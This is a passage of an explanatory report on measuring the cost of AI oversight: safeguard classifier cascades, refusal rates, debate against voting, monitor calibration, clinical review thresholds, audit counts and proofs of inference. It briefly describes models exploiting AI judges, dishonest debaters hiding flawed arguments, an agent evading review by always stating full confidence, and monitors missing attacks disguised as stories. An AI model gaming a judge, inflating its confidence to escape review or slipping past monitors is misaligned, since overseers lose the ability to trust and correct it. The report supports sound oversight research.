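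The escalation rate gives a rough check on the saving. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the saving should be 18-fold if the probe uses no compute and the escalated exchanges are of average length. A somewhat smaller figure would make sense if suspicious exchanges tend to be longer.

The paper also reports a test on stored exchanges about weapons, in which combining the probe with a small classifier took 100 times less computation than running that classifier on every exchange, and gave better protection. The baseline is similar to the one behind the 14-fold estimate, but the workload and the escalation threshold are different. The same research therefore yields 8-, 14-, 29-, 43- and 100-fold reductions, each correct for its own comparison.

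Readers can work most of this out because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the whole table and stated what the updated classifier contributed, whereas many claims that oversight is cheap give only a single ratio. The researchers also had people attack all four systems, so the table shows that the savings came without an obvious loss of protection. In 198,000 attempts against the production system, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

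The ranking by vulnerabilities is less certain than the ranking by cost. The rates for the last three systems are based on only two, five and one discoveries. A single discovery in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, above the last generation's 18.7. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed four of the eight questions and the testers' rewards before the last two rounds. The results are good evidence that the production system isn't much worse than its predecessors, but weaker evidence that it is better.

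### The baseline for refusals

The refusal figures depend on the baseline even more. Anthropic's announcement compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, a drop of 87%. The paper's table lists a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop 32%. The new system refuses 32% more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and 39% more than the two-stage cascade (0.036%).

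Most of the improvement on 0.38% therefore came before the new design. The last generation in the table has the same basic structure as the system in the 2025 paper, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers, but it refused about a fifth as often. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set theirs so that the system would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, while Sharma, Tong and colleagues allowed much higher rates.

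The two figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, or 19 extra refusals, so chance could easily have made it 0.2% or 0.55%. That system screened only for chemical weapons, while the later ones also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries, including any harmful ones, that the system would have refused during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without affecting users. The other three rates in the table come from each system's first week in production.

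A refusal rate of 0.05% is not a bad result, since the two systems that refused fewer queries used 8 and 43 times as much computation. The choice between the production system and the two-stage cascade trades 140 extra refusals per million queries for an eightfold saving in computation, which many operators would accept. Quoting only the 87% drop hides this trade.

### The guarded model as denominator

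Because overhead is a share of the guarded model's cost, the percentage can fall without any change in the cost of the classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated their overhead from list prices and a sample of real traffic, in which the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. At Anthropic's listed price of $0.80 per million input tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, classifying one exchange costs about 1.6 cents. The same classifiers have a very different overhead on three guarded models:

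| Guarded model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one exchange | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 2.2 cents | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 / $15 | 6.7 cents | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 / $75 | 33.5 cents | 4.8% |

The Sonnet row almost exactly matches the published overhead of 23.7%. Using the same classifiers with Opus 4 cuts the percentage overhead by a factor of five but saves no money, because the classifiers cost the same and Opus 4 costs more to run.

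This makes the new system's announced overhead harder to interpret. Anthropic announced an overhead of "roughly 1%" for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The production system uses 3.5% as much computation as the last generation, so the earlier figure of 4.8% for Opus implies a new overhead of 0.17%. The earlier figure of 23.7% for Sonnet implies 0.8%, which is closer to the announced 1% but applies to a different model.

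The two papers also appear to count computation differently. In the 2025 formula, answers make up only 3% of the tokens the classifiers read, so using a larger model for the answers could barely affect the total. In the 2026 table, the same change raises the total by half. The match between 0.8% and 1% may therefore be a coincidence, and it doesn't confirm either figure.

The production system guards Sonnet 4.5, whose tokens cost a fifth as much as those of Opus 4. If list prices reflect computing costs and the exchanges are equally long, a system that adds 1% to the computing cost of Opus 4 would add 5% to that of Sonnet 4.5. That would still be far below 23.7%, but the improvement would be about fivefold instead of 24-fold.

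Heiser warns of a related error, which is to divide the cost of oversight by the cost of the new system instead of the original one. The hypothetical service's $3,100 of oversight is 31% of the $10,000 it costs to run without oversight, but 24% of the total bill of $13,100. The gap between the two percentages grows with the cost of oversight. A monitor that costs as much as the service adds 100% to the original bill but makes up 50% of the new one.

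A team can avoid most of these problems by reporting the absolute cost per exchange beside the percentage. An operator who knows that the classifiers cost 1.6 cents per exchange can work out the overhead for any model and update it when prices change. If the price of the guarded model fell by 80% and the classifiers still cost 1.6 cents, an overhead of 4.8% would become 24%.

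## Equal budgets and equal protection

When one method costs more and works better, a good baseline isn't enough to decide between them. In the earlier example of AI agents that debate each item, eight agents caught 84% of harmful items for $1,200 a day, while one prompted model caught 80% for $100. Whether four more percentage points are worth an extra $1,100 a day depends on how much harm a missed item does, and operators will disagree about that.

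Researchers can avoid the disagreement by holding either the budget or the level of protection fixed. In an equal-budget comparison, every method gets the same amount of a named resource, and the best method is the one that catches the most harm. The single model would also get $1,200 a day, enough to score each item 12 times and average the scores. In an equal-protection comparison, every method has to catch the same share of harm at the same false positive rate, and the best method is the one that uses the least of the resource. The single model might reach 84% by scoring each item three times, for $300, or it might never reach 84%.

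### Debate against a majority vote

Researchers have often used equal-budget comparisons to test multi-agent debate. In a debate, several copies of a language model, or several different models, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The most common final answer is the group's answer. Three agents debating for three rounds make nine model calls, so if they beat a model that answers once, the reason could be the discussion or the eight extra attempts. The equal-budget baseline is therefore to ask the model nine times independently and take a majority vote, which is called self-consistency.

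Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* on 23 small open-weight models. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate (3 agents, 3 rounds) | Vote over 9 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
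| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate beat a single answer by four points on average, but it didn't beat a vote over nine samples. The vote was significantly better on commonsense questions and tied with debate on the other three tasks.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with repeated samples. In 53 of them, the system had no advantage over that baseline. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five samples 74.7%. Those five samples were the debating agents' own opening answers, so on average, voting on them without a debate was more accurate than debating.

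### Equal in which unit

Ferreira and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of answers generated. In other units, the budgets were far from equal:

| Resource | Debate's use, relative to nine samples |
|---|---|
| Answers generated | 1 |
| Tokens generated | 1.06 |
| Wall time | 1.61 |
| All tokens, read and generated | 3.42 |

The gap arises because each debating agent rereads a growing transcript in every round, so debate reads roughly ten times as many tokens as voting over independent samples. If a generated token costs five times as much as one the model reads, as in Anthropic's list prices, these figures imply that the debate costs about 1.7 times as much as the vote.

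Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate. With K agents and T rounds, where every agent rereads all the earlier messages, it is:

> equivalent samples = K × T + ½ × K² × T × (T − 1) × r

Here r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For three agents and three rounds, the formula gives 9 + 27r samples. A share of about 80% gives 31 samples, which matches the measured ratio of 3.42. If each agent read only the other agents' latest messages, the formula would be 9 + 12r, or about 19 samples. The second term grows with the square of the number of agents, so in debates with many agents, most of the tokens are read rather than written.

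Ferreira and colleagues could reach a conclusion without running 31 samples because the direction of an imbalance matters more than its size. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is that if a baseline uses no more resources than the debate and does at least as well, debate has no advantage at that budget. A higher score for debate shows an advantage only if the baseline used at least as much. The nine-sample vote used fewer total tokens and less time, so a tie counts against debate on both measures. But on the school maths problems, debate generated 16% fewer tokens than the vote and scored 0.2 points higher, so someone who pays only for generated tokens could still prefer debate there.

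A shared token limit doesn't guarantee equal token use either. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed each method up to 960 generated tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate between 422 and 518. With one of the two models, Llama 3.1 8B, debate was right 43.7% of the time and the vote 40.3%. By the rule above, this doesn't establish an advantage for debate, because the vote left most of its allowed tokens unused. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their limit a ceiling instead of a budget.

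Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, define the budget as a window of tokens that an agent must use for both reading and reasoning:

> tokens left for reasoning = window − question − (number of agents − 1) × message length − overhead

With a 1,200-token window, a 100-token question and 200-token messages, an agent in a group of five has 300 tokens left for reasoning after the other four agents' messages, ignoring overhead. An independent sampler has 1,100. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on four tasks, covering 980 combinations of model, task, window size and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them.

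That figure includes many near-ties. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the remaining 42.5%. The size of the window explains much of the pattern. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 percentage points, largely because some debating agents had almost no room to reason. From 6,000 tokens upwards, the lead was under one percentage point. Operators whose models have long windows can therefore expect debate to do about as well as voting and to cost more. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that debate did better than voting when each agent had its own window, so the ranking can depend on how the budget is defined.

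Technical limits can also handicap one method without anyone noticing. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some debate transcripts outgrew the memory window set for the model. The agents then returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong, and debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points. With larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. On a set of very hard science questions, the error favored debate. A cap on reasoning length cut off the independent samples used for voting mid-calculation, and debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points. When they raised the cap, voting was ahead by 0.6 points, which amounts to a tie.

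### Whether debate repairs errors

Debate corrects some mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

But voting over more samples also corrects mistakes. A vote over nine answers from the same mixed teams, without discussion, was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the teams that debated. Almost all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test on ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and was 87.0% after four.

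Debate can also introduce many new errors while correcting others. In Hu and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions, debate fixed 47 answers that the vote had wrong and spoiled 37 that the vote had right. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied why agents abandon correct answers, using teams of ten identical models. In some settings, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent recheck its own work alone, and were no more accurate.

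These results are consistent, but nearly all of the models are small, and most of the tasks have short answers that are easy to count. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a leading model gets almost everything right on these benchmarks, which leaves little for debate to improve.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The studies above test debate as a way to solve problems. In its proposed use for oversight, by contrast, two capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. A majority vote can't replace this, because a vote helps only when the model's errors vary from sample to sample. If a model consistently misleads its overseers, nine samples from it will agree on the same false answer.

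Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the judged form of debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the baseline, called consultancy, a single AI expert argues for one answer, which may be false, and the judge can question the expert. Accuracy did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

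Carro and colleagues gave debate and consultancy the same number of rounds, but their budgets were unequal. Two experts speak in each round of a debate, so there is about twice as much expert argument to generate and read. When the judges are human, their time is the scarce resource, so an equal-budget test would give both groups of judges the same number of minutes. It could also include a third group that spends those minutes with a search engine.

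In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with a consultancy in which only the proposer argued, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

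Here the critic's computation adds to the budget. Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison with a second independent consultant, so that both sides used the same amount of computation to generate answers, but their main results compare debate with a single consultant. Their most useful finding about the budget is that the judge did just as well when they removed the rebuttals from the debate, so one critique provides most of the benefit with less computation.

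Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback, and lists as a limitation that debate training is more expensive. None of these three studies has an equal-budget test as its main comparison. The evidence that debate helps a weaker judge is encouraging, at least for human judges, but it doesn't yet establish that debate is the best use of the money.

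### The cheapest monitor of all

Cost figures are comparable only among monitors that protect equally well. On cost alone, the best monitor would be one that never flags anything, since it costs nothing to run, raises no false alarms and needs no reviewers. Detection alone is also a poor basis for comparison, because a monitor can catch all the harm by flagging everything.

To compare monitors at the same false positive rate, a researcher first runs them all on the same sample of harmless traffic. For a rate of 0.04% on a million harmless exchanges, the researcher sets each monitor's threshold at its 400th-highest score, so that each raises 400 false alarms. The researcher then runs the monitors on harmful exchanges without changing the thresholds and counts how many each one catches.

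The next table does this for the hypothetical service, with invented monitors. As before, 100 of the day's million exchanges are harmful and each flag costs $6 to review.

| Monitor | Computation per day | Review per day | Total | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | $1 | $2,760 | $2,761 | 60 |
| Small classifier | $200 | $2,880 | $3,080 | 80 |
| Debate between two models | $1,500 | $2,850 | $4,350 | 75 |
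| Large classifier | $2,500 | $2,940 | $5,440 | 90 |

The probe, the small classifier and the large classifier form the cost-protection frontier, the set of options that no alternative beats on both cost and detection. The debate is off the frontier because the small classifier catches more harmful exchanges at a lower cost. An operator who needs to catch at least 75 harmful exchanges a day should choose the small classifier, and one who needs to catch at least 85 needs the large one.

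The probe uses 200 times less computation than the small classifier, but it catches less. Suppose that lowering its threshold until it catches 80 exchanges, as many as the classifier, raises its false alarms from 400 to 2,000. Review would then cost $12,480 a day, making the probe about four times as expensive as the classifier.

Calibrating to a low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, a rate of 0.04% means four false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.1%. The sample also has to resemble real traffic. Anthropic calibrated its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of public conversations, and all of them refused a smaller share of real traffic.

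### Human review needed to reach a target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, applies the equal-protection idea to human review. It tests 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then gives a verdict and states how confident it is. Under a simple policy, the hospital accepts the verdict if the stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a clinician reviews the case.

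The threshold should be the cheapest one that meets a reliability target, where reliability is the share of cases that the agent and the clinicians together get right:

> minimise: agent cost per case + review rate × cost of a review
>
> subject to: (1 − review rate) × accuracy on accepted cases + review rate × accuracy on reviewed cases ≥ target

A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases will often miss it on the next, because it partly fits chance features of the first set. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target, and then kept it fixed. A system qualified only if its reliability on the other 375 cases was high enough for 95% confidence that its true reliability met the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies chosen with the five-point margin qualified, compared with 46%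 of those chosen without it.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so more of the review time went to cases that needed it.

Sending cases to review at random is a baseline for that confidence signal. With the five-point margin, the working target is 81%, and by the formula above either system would need random review of about 48% of cases to reach it. Selecting cases by confidence instead therefore reduced the share of cases reviewed by roughly 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and roughly 19 for Sonnet 5.

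Sonnet 5 requires 0.096 fewer reviews per case than GPT-5.4. If a review costs $20, that saves $1.92 per case, so Sonnet 5 is cheaper overall unless running it costs at least $1.92 more per case than running GPT-5.4.

The protection in this comparison is not exactly equal. Both systems exceeded the target on the second half of the cases, with GPT-5.4 reaching 82.8% reliability and Sonnet 5 reaching 85.6%. This strengthens the result, since Sonnet 5 was more reliable with less review. For other pairs, the overshoot makes the comparison misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%, but Qwen's reliability was 87.4% and MiniMax's 80.9%. Systems that state only a few distinct confidence levels have few thresholds to choose from, so they may have to use one that far exceeds the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels, and the only threshold that met the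 target sent every case to a clinician. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a whole range of targets.

GLM-5.2's result shows why the second set of cases matters. It needed the least review, 10.9%, and its measured reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. But it failed because the margin of error extended below the target, to 72.5%. With a safety margin large enough to qualify, it would have needed review of 32.0% of cases, more than Sonnet 5.

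Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of reviewed cases right, but no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. That assumption accounts for about 35 of GPT-5.4's 82.8 points of reliability. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right 67.7% of the time. The cases marked for review are the hardest for the agents, so clinicians might well do worse on them than on typical cases.

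### What an average leaves out

Two monitors with the same detection rate on a test set may offer very different protection against attackers who adapt. Google DeepMind's probe had an average error close to the language model's, but it missed twice as many attacks disguised as stories. An attacker who finds such a weakness can use it every time, and the test-set average then no longer describes the attacks the monitor faces.

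An average catch rate also understates the risk from someone who can try repeatedly. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. To show that two systems protect equally well against attackers, testers have to spend similar effort attacking each one, as they did in the comparison of Anthropic's classifiers.

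The weak point in the clinical study would be the confidence score, because the agent under review supplies it. An agent that always claimed to be certain would never be reviewed, even if it had no intent to deceive. Gemini models already stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Training can produce the same problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that, with current models and methods, models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

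Averages also count all failures equally. Two agents can both be right 76% of the time even if one makes only minor errors and the other occasionally endangers a patient. Chatrath and colleagues' framework allows an extra constraint, such as a limit on the probability of a severe failure or on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. It is hard to check that a system meets such a limit, because a test of 375 cases will probably contain no example of a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases.

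### How many clean audits a guarantee takes

If a system fails in a share q of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all free of failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q, an auditor needs enough clean cases that such a run would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were q or higher:

> (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
>
> n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

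The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean audits, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. Even a perfect score on the 375 clinical cases would have shown only that the failure rate was below 0.8%.

The table shows the cost of these audits at two prices. The lower is $6, for a six-minute review in the hypothetical service. The higher is $150, for a 90-minute expert audit like those of AI research records described earlier, at an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

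| Failure rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Cost at $6 each | Cost at $150 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $1,800 | $45,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $180,000 | $4.5 million |

The lower row takes 45,000 hours at the expert rate, or more than 20 years for one person. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to estimate rare failures from a network's weights, without sampling.

The number of audits needed is usually higher, for two reasons. First, auditors miss some failures. If they notice only a share s of them, the number of clean audits needed rises to 3 ÷ (q × s), so an auditor who catches half of all failures needs 600 clean audits to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Second, the rule requires every audit to be clean, and a good system can fail that test by bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits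 without a failure. If one failure turns up, the auditor needs about 474 audits in total to support the same claim.

Random audits are an expensive way to check whether a monitor misses rare harm. If the hypothetical service's operator spent $180,000 auditing 30,000 unflagged exchanges and found no harm, it could conclude only that fewer than about 100 harmful exchanges a day get past the monitor. The service has only 100 harmful exchanges a day, so that would be true even if the monitor caught almost nothing. Showing that fewer than 20 get past would take about 150,000 clean audits and cost $900,000, as much as the service costs to run for 90 days. Testing the monitor on exchanges already known to be harmful is far cheaper. If it catches all 300 in a test, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, but only of attacks like the ones in the test.

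## Checking a result compared with producing it again

Anyone who doubts a computed result can produce it again and compare the two. This is called re-execution, and it is the natural baseline for verification because it needs no new method. It adds 100% to the computation used for the original work, so a more sophisticated check is worth having only if it adds less than that and is about as reliable.

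For some tasks, checking a result takes less work than producing it again. Solving a hard sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means looking at each row, column and box. Checking the sum of a million numbers takes about as much work as adding them up, because the checker has to read every number to be sure of the total. Running a program again also doesn't reveal a fault in the program if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

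### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which has a very efficient check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds. Suppose someone supplies a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and tests whether

> A × (B × r) = C × r

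This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, at 2n² FLOPs each. Multiplying A by B again in the ordinary way takes 2n³ FLOPs, which is n/3 times as many as the check. The table compares the two for n = 4,096, on a chip that can do about 1,000 trillion FLOPs per second and move 3.35 terabytes per second.

| | Multiplying again | One random check |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
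| Time for the arithmetic | 0.14 ms | 0.0001 ms |
| Data to move, at 16 bits per number | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| Time to move the data | 0.03 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Time if the chip does both at once | 0.14 ms | 0.03 ms |

The check needs 1,365 times fewer FLOPs than producing the result again but is only about five times faster, because it still has to read all three matrices and memory traffic limits its speed.

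With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. A wrong entry in C affects the total for its row if the matching number in r is 1, but not if it is 0. Whatever the rest of r contains, at most one of these two values can make the errors in the row cancel out.

Repeating the check with k independent random lists reduces the chance of missing an error to at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 lists. The checker can test all 20 while reading the matrices once, so the time stays close to 0.03 milliseconds. The checker has to pick the lists after receiving C, since a producer who knew them in advance could arrange errors that cancel.

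Chips round the numbers in a neural network, which weakens the guarantee. Even a correct product gives two slightly different lists, so the checker has to accept small differences. Each entry of C × r is the sum of about 2,048 entries of C. If their rounding errors are independent, the sum's error is typically about 45 times (the square root of 2,048) that of one entry. The test will usually miss a single wrong entry whose error is smaller than that, and repeating it with the same tolerance doesn't help much. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem, but converting a model to it can change the model's answers.

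### Proofs of outsourced computation

A client who pays another company to run a computation can't see whether the company did it properly. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, survey a general solution from theoretical computer science. The company's computer, called the prover, sends a proof along with the result, and the client's computer, called the verifier, checks the proof. Walfish and Blumberg quote a 1991 paper describing how a single reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" this way.

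There are three kinds of work to count. The prover has to construct a proof as well as do the computation. The verifier has to check each proof. There may also be set-up work, which someone does once for each program or model.

A variant of Freivalds' check is a simple example of a check that requires set-up. When a language model writes one token, its layers multiply fixed weight matrices by lists of activations. For one such matrix W and list x, the result is y. The original check saves no computation here, because using W even once takes as much computation as redoing the work. But a client can choose a secret random list r in advance, calculate r × W once, and then check each product by comparing (r × W) × x with r × y. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the set-up takes 34 million FLOPs, the same as one re-execution, and each check takes about 16,000. From the second product onwards, the set-up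 and checks together take less computation than re-executing every product.

The break-even formula for probes applies here too. Re-execution has no fixed cost, so the formula becomes:

> break-even number of runs = set-up cost ÷ (cost of re-execution − cost of verification)

Below that break-even number, re-execution takes less work. If verifying a proof takes as much work as re-execution, the client never breaks even. The formula also leaves out the prover's work, which the client will probably pay for through the price.

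A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular language model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but generating the proof takes a very long time. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking a provider's outputs when honest runs can differ, cites one system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds per forward pass for a model with 13 billion. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof.

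Re-execution is a strong baseline for language models because checking an answer this way can be much faster than writing it. To write a 2,000-token answer, a model with 7 billion parameters makes 2,000 passes in sequence and fetches 14 gigabytes of weights for each. This takes at least 8 seconds on the chip described above if it serves one user at a time. A checker who already has the answer can feed it through the model in a single pass, which takes the same 28 trillion FLOPs but only 0.03 seconds at the chip's peak speed. A client with such a chip and a copy of the weights could therefore check the answer faster than zkLLM's verifier can check a proof. The proofs are useful mainly to clients who lack the chip or aren't allowed to have the weights.

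The prover may be able to use the same shortcut. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. If one proof can cover a single pass over the finished answer, proving it would take 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Newer methods are much faster, partly because some of them check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider first commits to all the intermediate values of the run by publishing a short code that would expose any later change to them. The provider then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verifying takes 12.44, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines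 can work at once, which shortens the wait without reducing the total work.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports the lowest overhead. A model with 13 billion parameters took 10.165 seconds to write 512 tokens on an A100 chip, and the prover added 0.97% to this time and the verifier 0.12%. The verifier is about 830 times faster than generating the tokens again, but only 3.5 times faster than a single pass over the finished tokens, which takes about 13 trillion FLOPs, or 0.043 seconds at the A100's peak speed. The prover and verifier together take 0.11 seconds, more than twice as long as that pass. Real chips run below their peak speed, so the pass would take longer and this gap is probably smaller.

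A client can also rerun only a random sample of answers. Suppose the provider of the hypothetical service secretly uses a cheaper model for at least 1% of its million daily exchanges. By the rule for clean audits, rerunning 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. At a cent each, the reruns cost $3 a day, an overhead of 0.03%. Proving all million exchanges instead would require about 4,500 chips running around the clock, if each zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on one chip.

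Sampling works badly when a single answer matters. If a provider tampers with one of a million exchanges, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it, so a client who depends on that answer has to check it directly. Comparing two runs is also difficult, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. The client therefore needs a tolerance, as in Freivalds' check, and a provider who changes the model only slightly could stay within it.

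Even a perfect proof shows only which computation produced an output, and that output can still be false or harmful. For oversight, proofs may be most useful when an auditor has to rely on the developer to run a probe, because a proof would let the auditor confirm that the developer ran the agreed probe on the agreed model.

### Counting human judgments in debate

Proofs like these need a task with a precise mathematical definition. Whether a contract clause is fair, for example, depends on human judgment, which the verifier can consult but can't reduce to equations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the main theorems about proofs from a single prover fail for tasks that depend on human judgment. The paper uses two competing AI systems instead and counts each human judgment as an operation.

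The basic idea is that one system writes out every step of its work, its rival points to a step that it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does little work and that the honest debater doesn't need vastly more computation than the task itself. In the original theory of debate, the honest side might have needed exponentially many steps. For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, with consistent human judgments, the 2023 theorem gives:

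> each debater's work: of order T × log T
>
> judge's computation: of order S × log T
>
> human judgments: a constant number, however large T is

Suppose a task has a million steps and a person needs six minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 100,000 hours. If a debate required the person to judge only 10 steps, it would take one hour of their time. But ignoring constant factors, each debater would do a million times log₂ of a million steps, or about 20 million. Together, the two debaters would do about 40 times as much work as the task itself.

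The count of judgments leaves out how long each one takes and whether the person gets it right. It also depends on the debaters being able to break the task into steps that a careful person could judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites another difficulty, the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. If the rival can't find the flaw, the judge never sees it. The constant also applies to a single debate, so training on 10,000 debates at an hour of human time each would take 10,000 hours.

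Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (zeros or ones) of the debate and the original input the judge has to read. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit of about a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, and then its two inputs and its output:

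> bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3 = 23

The judge reads 23 bits of a transcript that contains more than a million. By design, the definition excludes the length of the transcript, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the count includes none of the debaters' work. A bit also does not correspond to a fixed amount of human time. A person can compare three bits in a second but may need an hour to decide whether one sentence of a contract follows from another.

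*How to Avoid Debate* develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult outside judgments. These would remove the need for a second debater.

### The cost of checking formal proofs

Formal mathematics separates the cost of producing a result from the cost of checking it more sharply than debate does. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, also written by Claude.

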